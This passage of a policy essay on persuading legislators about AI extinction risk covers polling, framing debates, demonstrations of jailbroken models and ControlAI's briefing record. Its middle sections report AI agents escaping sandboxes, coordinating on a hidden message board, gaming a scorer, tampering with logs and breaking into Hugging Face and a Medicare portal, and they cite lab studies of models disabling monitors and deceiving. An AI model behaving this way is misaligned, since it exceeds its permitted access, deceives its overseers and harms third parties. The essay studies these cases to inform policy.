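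Support for regulation is already so high that a message has little room to raise it. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safeguards, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When respondents had to choose between oversight and an alternative, 59% to 78% chose oversight, depending on the wording. When they were simply asked to agree or disagree, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the lower figures are probably a better guide, but even those are majorities. In Britain, *UK Compass* also found strong support for more active regulation in a survey of 2,774 adults.

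Priority is a different matter. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues by importance to Americans in March 2026, though it was rising faster than any other. Blue Rose Research also found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast. A senator who reads both results will conclude that her voters would like her to do something about AI and won't punish her if she doesn't. This is the gap that Trippenbach and colleagues want to close, and messages about jobs and children may well be the right tool for it. (The ranking is also from before the summer's incidents, so AI may have climbed since.)

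Some sponsors measure an outcome unrelated to AI policy. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) points out that the last slide of another Blue Rose report is about finding rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". A message can do that without making voters better informed about AI. ITIF is a technology think tank with its own position to defend, but readers can check the slide themselves.

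The 2025 study is a good guide to what constituents might write to their legislator about, but a poor guide to what would persuade her in a private meeting. A message that gets voters to sign a petition has to compete with everything else in their day, which favours dangers they already recognise. A legislator in a private meeting has set aside the time. She can draft an amendment or call a hearing, and she may have to explain later why she did nothing.

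### Whether to say what you are really afraid of

Trippenbach and colleagues think nearer harms can lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their example is the public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A government that responds by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers could later use those rules against worse dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy became environmental policy.

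They concede it could easily go wrong. A parliament might respond to the suicides with age limits for chatbots, feel it has dealt with AI, and move on. Age limits may be a good idea, but they would not help keep an agent inside a company's test environment.

Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, thinks this outcome is likely. He argues that remedies for deepfakes, or even for terrorists with chatbots, would not prevent superintelligence, and he doubts that the world will respond adequately to a danger nobody has described to it. He also thinks there may not be enough time to introduce the subject gradually over several years. He adds that people notice when a speaker is arguing for something the speaker considers secondary, and that in his experience they respond better to frank talk of extinction.

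Soares's evidence for the last two points is mostly anecdotal. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a far greater worry. The reaction of one official who already agreed with Soares doesn't show how other officials would react.

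He also cites the advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals; five praised it strongly and one praised it with reservations. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly. Candour seems to have interested them but not yet produced the outcome he needed.

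A disagreement about California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from experience which message works. The bill would, in Soares's description, more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for much stronger rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares was wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed because politicians saw it as an ordinary attempt to regulate a promising industry. In his view, people naturally don't believe in a mortal danger when the proposed remedy is a yearly report. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations and so isn't evidence for one over the other.

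Some of the sharpest criticism of strategic framing comes from a sceptic of extinction risk. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, despite deep disagreement with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI. Anyone who picks a theme from a MaxDiff table without caring much about it is open to this criticism, but someone who is honestly worried about both jobs and extinction is not.

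Asking for less than one wants can also do harm that no message test would detect. Connor Leahy and Gabe describe meeting many people who want progress towards AGI to stop but think this infeasible, so they ask only for milder measures, taking care never to lie outright. If enough people do this, legislators will reasonably conclude that hardly anyone serious wants a halt, and a halt will remain infeasible.

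Soares has the better case on honesty. A minister who doesn't know that the speaker mainly fears loss of control can't ask whether the proposed law would prevent it, and she would surely want to. But the speaker can begin with something else without hiding that fear. The Engagious script begins with jobs and data centres and still reaches catastrophe, so a listener who stays to the end knows what the speaker thinks, though one who leaves after ten minutes may not.

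In a private meeting, it is safer to state the existential stakes first, in terms the listener can follow, and then show how the proposals fit the nearer concerns she may already have. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, a contribution to an online discussion about how to talk to officials in Washington, recommends this order. No experiment has compared it with the one Engagious recommends, but Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that starting with existential risk wouldn't make her care less about nearer harms. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, goes further and says that those who advised his group, ControlAI, to talk about "current issues" instead were simply wrong.

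Someone who briefs ministers' advisers and senior civil servants in Europe argues that framing isn't the main obstacle. He guesses that 2% of the policymakers he deals with have heard enough about the danger to have an opinion, another 10% or so have heard something, mostly dismissals like LeCun's, and the remaining 88%, including some in important AI governance posts, have never had the conversation at all. He thinks having more people hold meetings would help the campaign much more than a better message would.

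These are one man's guesses about his own contacts, and because he gives briefings for a living, he is likely to see a shortage of them. But his guesses fit what García Martínez found in the UK. If they are even roughly right, an advocate would do better to use either of two openings in twenty more offices than to spend a month choosing between them. Framing would still matter, because most of the officials in those offices would be hearing the argument for the first time.

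## Demonstrations and real incidents as evidence

To accept the case for loss of control, a policymaker has to accept six steps, most of which she can only imagine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, she could read about three of them in a newspaper: a company was running agents, the agents did things their makers hadn't intended, and the people in charge noticed too late to stop them. Since she now knew these things could happen, she only had to decide what followed from them.

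Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that policymakers should stop asking whether advanced models might one day break into systems and ask whether existing rules can cope with models that already do. That seems right about the risk of hacking. It is much less clear what a break-in shows about the risk of human extinction, and an alarmed legislator can easily move from the first risk to the second without noticing.

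### What members of Congress saw

On 22 April 2026 a Department of Homeland Security research centre and the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door demonstration of "jailbroken" AI models, which lack the usual safeguards. Every member of the House of Representatives could attend. According to *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the committee, the researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them produced a plan. Members could also question the jailbroken models. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

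The members who spoke to reporters afterwards were shaken. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Rep. August Pfluger of Texas called what he had seen "very scary" and Rep. Andy Ogles of Tennessee said Congress was "light years behind". Both are Republicans, whose party has mostly preferred encouraging AI to restricting it.

The session was good evidence that a model without safeguards will help someone plan an attack, but not of loss of control, because the models did what their users told them to do. LeCun could have watched the whole session without changing his mind about extinction. Three seconds is also too little time to find out whether an answer would work, or whether an ordinary internet search would have found the same thing. The organisers hid the models' names, so members couldn't ask another expert about them later.

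The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a more careful demonstration. In the spring of 2026, its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got a plan for an attack in the United States from each within 12 hours. They then consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that the GAO conceded the details were "not novel" and that many were already on the internet. The chatbots mainly added speed, doing in hours what might have taken a person weeks or months. That claim is smaller than the one most members took away from the April session, but more useful because it identifies what has changed.

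AI companies give demonstrations too. In May 2026 Anthropic showed the same House committee its model Mythos finding flaws in software live, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The trade publication CyberScoop reported that the cybersecurity subcommittee's chairman planned a hearing on the subject and that the committee's Democrats asked for a classified briefing. The drawback of a company demonstrating its own product is that whatever alarms the committee also advertises the product.

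### From a laboratory study to a Senate hearing

For about a year and a half, people who wanted to show policymakers an AI system working against its operators had to rely on laboratory tests. The best known come from a December 2024 study of six leading models by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. In each test, the researchers gave the model a goal and let it discover that the people in charge wanted something else. Five of the six models schemed in at least one test, for example by switching off a monitoring system. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent, keeping up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

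Critics said the tests were contrived. In most of them, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and left the means of cheating where it would find them. Apollo did see some scheming without such strong instructions, but the study didn't show how often models would scheme in ordinary use. A legislator could reasonably conclude that it showed what models can do under conditions arranged to allow it.

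Those six models are now long out of date, and the evidence since then includes behaviour that no researcher staged. When Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, he could cite July's events as evidence. He said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

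### Two break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and compromised both its own research systems and Hugging Face's.

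Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, told the same Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR had investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test. They then spent several days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. Painter told the senators that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

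In the second case, an OpenAI agent had instructions to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

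OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, during a review of past runs prompted by the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company first told the Australian government at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

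### What follows from the Hugging Face break-in

An argument from the Hugging Face incident to catastrophe depends on four claims: that the incident happened, that the agents pursued a goal nobody intended, that stronger systems would do the same more dangerously, and that the result could be a catastrophe.

Nobody seriously disputes that the event happened. OpenAI and Hugging Face both described it, and METR and Redwood confirmed the main facts. The evidence on how it came about has gaps. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, dates the start of the behaviour to May.

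On the second link, LeCun says that the agents did as they were told and the sandboxes leaked. His point about the sandboxes has considerable support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. A trade article, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), puts that reading in its title. But a leaky sandbox doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out, and nobody had told them to pool their work on a secret message board or interfere with logs. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend) as of security.

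LeCun could answer that OpenAI had told the agents to get a high score, and that they pursued one ruthlessly. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of a Planned Obsolescence article about the investigation similarly suggested that a system trying very hard to finish a task may find that hiding things helps. This is plausible, but it gives the sceptical position only limited support, because Bengio's argument about loopholes never required a machine to want anything beyond its task. Trying to fool the scorer is also a mild form of the reward tampering he warned about. The evidence therefore quite strongly supports a modest version of the second link, in which the agents used means that their makers had not intended and would have forbidden. It is much less certain whether the agents had a separate goal of their own.

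This link faces two other objections. The first is that the test was contrived, because OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and weakened their safeguards. The Medicare case partly answers this, since that agent had an ordinary research task, though it also lacked the safeguards of public models. The second objection is that this was just another software failure. Ordinary programs also crash, leak data and run up bills, but they don't usually conceal what they have done.

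The evidence for the third link is thin. A more capable system with the same tendency would do more damage, but one summer's incidents can't show that the tendency will stay the same. Better training might reduce it, and a model that understands people better might cheat less, as Mitchell would expect. Hobbhahn testified that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. When a senator asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in ways people can't follow, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen reasoning of that kind in an OpenAI model. His testimony is a reason to worry about supervision, but to establish a trend, someone would have to run the same test on successive models under the same containment, and newer models often detect that they are in a test.

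According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. LeCun's account would be more plausible if the cause was an isolated mistake in training, and Bengio's would be more plausible if the usual methods produce such behaviour whenever models become capable enough.

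The break-in provides hardly any evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The agents were trying to beat a test, and nobody died. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and perhaps the last one we will get. This was her personal view, and the investigators' findings about July could not show whether it is correct. Aviation regulators can learn from near misses because they also have crashes to compare them with, but policymakers have no AI catastrophe to compare with this incident.

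Rough numbers can illustrate how much the break-in should change someone's estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose that before July a legislator gave a 30% chance that AI agents would use harmful methods nobody had intended, a 50% chance that stronger systems would then do so in much more dangerous ways, and a 10% chance that this would end in catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 1.5% chance of catastrophe. If the break-in raises her first figure to 90%, the total becomes 4.5%. Her colleague, who trusts LeCun, puts the last two figures at 10% and 0.1%, so even if he accepts the same 90%, his total is about one in 11,000. They would then mostly agree about agents but disagree about catastrophe almost as much as before.

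She should also be careful about giving the Medicare break-in the same weight as the first case, because both come from one company during one summer and may share a cause. Information Age's report that Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites adds more, because it makes it harder to blame everything on OpenAI's practices. The volume of work also matters, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs and the company has notified more than 100 organisations. Even if only one run in ten million went wrong, a billion runs would produce a hundred cases. A sceptic who says such behaviour is extremely rare and a legislator who worries that it will keep happening could therefore both be right.

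### What legislators did next

Congress responded slowly at first. On 3 August Representatives Ogles, who had attended the April session, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had got past the safeguards (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and sent Sam Altman 16 questions. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The same day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence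 and pause advanced AI development until a regulator sets safety rules (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)).

The break-in can't explain all of this. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier, and Hawley's letter cited Anthropic researchers who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill that week. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. An insider's warning may therefore have moved these senators more than the attack did, though it might have had less effect without the attack.

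Hawley's hearing on 30 September, where Painter and Hobbhahn testified, showed that senators can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about policy. Hawley wanted AI firms to pay for damage caused by reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, also Republicans, heard the same witnesses and stressed that the United States must not fall behind China. The Democrat Gary Peters shared some of that worry, but his colleague Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. The senators disagreed about China without needing to dispute what had happened at Hugging Face.

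By early December, Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress in January, but members had not agreed on a bill. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals, which include federal safety standards, continuous independent testing and compulsory incident reports. Some members also want companies to keep a "kill switch". A legislator who accepts only the first link can support nearly all of these, even if she thinks LeCun is right about the cause. Supporting Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence requires accepting the last two links as well. Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's chatbot tests and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

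Australia moved faster, perhaps because the victim was its own government. On 6 October Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He called the break-in "not super sophisticated" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*) and said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. He promised compulsory reporting and an AI safety regulator, with a bill to follow in 2027 (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

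Albanese's promise goes further than the review, which recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting (recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't see what government agencies think caused the break-in.

### When an example turns out to be wrong

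In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator because he kept stopping it from hitting targets. Newspapers around the world repeated the story. The colonel then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, not a simulation that anyone had run. Anyone who had cited the story in a briefing then had to make an embarrassing correction or hope that the legislator hadn't seen the retraction.

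Accounts of real incidents can change. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had gone into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. A month later, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had found a cheat within hours and then worked for days on deceiving the scorer. The later account is more worrying, so an advocate who repeated the first one understated his own case. The new details could as easily have made the incident less worrying.

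Selection is a subtler problem, because a genuine recording can still mislead. Suppose a model does something alarming in 1% of runs. A demonstrator who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A committee shown only a recording of that run would probably think the behaviour was common. A staffer can guard against this by asking how many attempts there were, what instructions the model had, which safeguards were off and whether anyone independent repeated the test.

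She should also ask how old the model is. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that when the GAO published its chatbot results in November, OpenAI replied that the tests had been done months earlier on an older ChatGPT and that its safeguards had improved considerably since. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, and it doesn't make the GAO's findings false. But if a senator tells a hearing that ChatGPT will plan an attack, an opponent may have just tried the current version and been refused.

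A misleading demonstration can discredit later ones as well as itself. If a legislator decides that a group would have shown her something frightening whether or not the danger was real, the group's next demonstration should not change her mind, even if it is sound. She may also come to distrust people who had nothing to do with the first one. An advocate who discovers a mistake should therefore correct it quickly, before she hears about it from a lobbyist.

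Reassuring demonstrations deserve the same suspicion. A sceptic who shows a committee a chatbot failing a simple puzzle has also picked one result out of many, and so has a company that shows its model refusing to help a terrorist. All four chatbots in the GAO's tests refused at first.

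## Briefing legislators: field experiments and campaign records

Most advice on briefing legislators comes from people who do it for a living and want it to work. Political scientists have also run experiments in which they randomly chose which serving politicians received a message. Hardly any of this research is about AI and none of it is about extinction, but it is the best evidence on what politicians do when given information.

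### Experiments on serving politicians

The largest experiment about AI measured attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) partnered with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices got a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others got neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control group got a description of the think tank instead. Every email included an invitation to a webinar.

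The researchers then counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The percentages are relative increases, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story.

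In a London School of Economics blog post, Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, which goes beyond what they measured. A staffer may click on a link out of curiosity or because she thinks the email is nonsense, and nobody asked the legislators what they believed before or after. The experiment is more useful for showing who responds. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more than those in legislatures with fewer resources, and offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more than those in states that had.

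Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether information changes legislators' positions. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen state legislators received policy research on pending bills. He told the Niskanen Center, in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern legislature and met with about 75 of its members. Legislators responded to the research, and their positions also affected their colleagues' positions. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) concludes that changing one person's mind can lead others to follow.

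An outside campaigner may not get the same reception, because Zelizer worked for a group of the legislators' own colleagues. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did.

Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that research can change what governments do. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, and revised their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and no mayor's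 career depended on opposing them.

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) studied a subject on which politicians already had strong views, public versus private services. They showed 954 Danish local politicians satisfaction figures for two providers of a service and asked which had done better. When the politicians knew that one provider was public and the other private, many misread the figures in favour of the kind they preferred. Politicians given more evidence relied more heavily on their existing attitudes, although the researchers had expected more evidence to correct the misreading.

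Most legislators have little settled opinion about losing control of AI, so for now they may respond more like the Brazilian mayors than the Danish councillors. If the parties take fixed positions on AI, advocates should expect results closer to Baekgaard's. The mayors are a weaker guide to whether legislators would act, because a mayor can try reminder letters and stop if they fail, whereas a law restricting advanced AI would be costly and have powerful opponents, and its benefits might never be visible.

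### Getting a meeting

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff in Washington. He was working for the Center for AI Safety, though the trip was his own idea, and he had almost no policy experience. He describes the trip, under the name Orpheus, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath. Before going, he consulted 10 to 20 people working on AI governance. Most of them had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and a fairly prominent one told him not to go.

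He began with a short mass email to staff who covered technology. The number of replies impressed him, but ChatGPT was six months old and offices were desperate for someone to explain it. García Martínez also began with cold emails in the UK, after finding that searching for members already interested in AI was slow and reached few people. She attributes much of her success to persistence. A legislator who doesn't answer two emails may have had a full inbox on both days, and some thanked her for writing again. She tries to end each meeting by asking which colleague she should see next.

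Messages from constituents can help too. *Call Your Legislator* reports an experiment in Michigan in which randomly chosen state legislators heard from constituents about a particular bill. This raised the probability that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points. ControlAI's experience suggests that emails achieve less when no vote is coming. Its British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures on its campaign statement.

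García Martínez also brings polls to meetings, including a YouGov survey commissioned by ControlAI in which 79% of Britons supported a UK regulator for AI. She says most parliamentarians have received it well, though some care about polls more than others. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports a field experiment in which most US state legislators weren't interested in learning what the public thought. A poll may reassure a legislator who already wants to act, but an advocate probably shouldn't spend five minutes of a short meeting on it.

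### In the room

ControlAI opens its briefings with the 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories, as Wasil did once the statement was out. British advocates can also quote Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A governing-party MP can repeat her own minister's words more safely than a campaigner's. These quotations show that important people are worried, but sceptics can also quote a Turing Award winner, Yann LeCun.

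The advocate then has to explain the background, and both Wasil and García Martínez had to start with more basic explanations than they expected. Congressional staff asked Wasil what a large language model was and how many companies built the most advanced ones. British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, it isn't because an engineer programmed it to. García Martínez replaces terms such as "frontier systems" with plain descriptions and explains how training works before she mentions scheming.

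Wasil listed loss of control among several dangers and rarely made it his main point. Looking back, he would have emphasised it more. Staffers were less sceptical than he had feared, and several said they could easily see how AI might threaten global security. But many who took extinction seriously had no plans to work on it and, as he describes it, were glad that someone else was thinking about it. An advocate may therefore convince a staffer of the danger without moving it up the staffer's long list of priorities.

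An article by Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, is a good example of a legislator repeating a clear message after a briefing. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026), he quotes or cites Dario Amodei, the head of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report*. He also uses the argument from competition, but says much less about why a machine would escape control. The article would not help him answer a colleague who asked about LeCun's guardrails.

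Objections are often political. Staffers asked Wasil how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China, and some wanted to discuss deepfakes. In Britain, García Martínez met a kind of despair about whether governments that can't remove videos of suicides from the internet could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. She replies that this is why governments should act before companies release it. That is an argument for urgency, but it doesn't address the doubt about whether governments are competent to do the job. A legislator who raises that doubt deserves to hear which rule the advocate wants and who would enforce it.

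Neither Wasil nor García Martínez recommends bluffing. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) advises briefers to say plainly when a question is outside their expertise and how certain they are of each claim. Many people in Parliament sound sure, so confidence is poor evidence of competence. She also advises against changing the message from party to party, partly because legislators talk to each other.

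### The ask and what comes after

A parliamentarian interrupted one of García Martínez's explanations to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" He said he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. She has since tried to mention possible next steps earlier. A backbencher can put a question to a minister, speak in a debate or sign a statement without first solving the whole problem.

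Many staffers in Washington asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he was proposing, but he had none. He had helped write a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation, and he later wished he had made it much shorter. Halfway through the trip, he began bringing a one-page summary. About one office in ten said its member was very interested and might introduce or help lead a bill.

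Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. He says staff often ask what some other group thinks of a draft bill, because few offices want to back one that can't pass. To answer, an advocate needs to have already spoken to the industry, the open-source developers and the civil rights groups, not only to people who share his fears.

García Martínez recommends deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are essential. A campaigner for carbon pricing, for example, may prefer a tax but accept tradable permits. For a bill on AI testing, an advocate might insist on independent inspectors but let the legislator choose which department employs them.

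The first meeting is usually the least productive. Wasil thinks most of his effect came from a minority of staffers who later sent him questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on a proposal. He counted about four who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. The Center for AI Policy tried to meet most congressional staff responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter.

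Advocates can also leave a printed document with the offices they visit. *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, by Torres, is a four-page example for congressional offices that covers expert warnings, polling, incidents and proposed policies. Torres's companion card, *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, lists statistics and replies to common objections for the advocate's own use. The card describes ControlAI's lessons as coming from "140+ congressional briefings", but those briefings were with British parliamentarians and their staff. The mistake is harmless while the card stays private, but if an advocate repeated it in a meeting, a staffer who looked it up might question the card's other numbers.

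### What ControlAI's figures measure

ControlAI has the most detailed public record of any campaign on this subject. Its UK team asked parliamentarians to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In the second, they praise specialised AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

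The most thorough assessment of the results is by lgonza (2026) and a co-author. The table gives ControlAI's reported figures by date.

| Date | Meetings | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | 1 in 3 signed | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only | Over 100 signatories in total | García Martínez |
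| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 signatories in total; a claimed conversion rate of about 48.5% | lgonza |

Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The 48.5% conversion rate excludes people who signed by email or had already agreed before the meeting. If all 160 meetings had been first meetings with one undecided parliamentarian each, that rate would give about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come some other way. Some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff, so the number who signed because of a meeting may well be below 78.

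The rate also seems to have risen steeply. A third of the first 70 is about 23 people. If the total later reached 78 out of 160, about 60% of the next 90 people must have signed, unless some of the first 70 signed late. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, and it also had more help from existing supporters. García Martínez says that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the supporters began to introduce colleagues and the campaign spread by itself. This fits Zelizer's finding that legislators follow one another, though García Martínez also credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

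These figures don't show how many signatures the briefings caused. Parliamentarians chose whether to accept a meeting, and by lgonza's count the 125 signatories are about 9% of all UK parliamentarians. If ControlAI briefed the other 91%, it should expect a much lower signing rate. Some of those who signed after a briefing might also have signed after reading a letter, since other people did.

ControlAI could learn more about its effect on legislators without refusing anyone a briefing. It wants to reach every legislator eventually but can't meet them all at once, so it could choose at random whom to invite first. After six months, it could compare how many of those invited and how many of those still waiting had signed, asked a question in Parliament or supported an amendment. The invited group would have to include legislators who declined. The comparison would probably understate the effect,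 because legislators in the first group would talk to those in the second, but it would be far better evidence than a conversion rate.

The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and most of their figures come from ControlAI. In a March summary, Andrea (2026) of ControlAI reports that about one in two UK lawmakers the organisation briefs go on to support its campaign, but this is also the organisation's own count.

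lgonza's comparison with eight other British campaigns gives some sense of scale. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year. ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, a rate of about 94 a year. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, and counting from then would reduce the rate to about 75 a year, which is still fast for a team of roughly three. But Zero Hour asks people to back a specific bill, while ControlAI's statement asked the government to do what it had already promised. The evaluators rate both requests as equally demanding, which seems generous to ControlAI.

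ControlAI's record is good evidence on a narrower question, whether legislators will sign a statement that contains the word "extinction". When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything with that word in it. More than a hundred parliamentarians then signed, which refutes the prediction even without a control group.

### From a signature to a law

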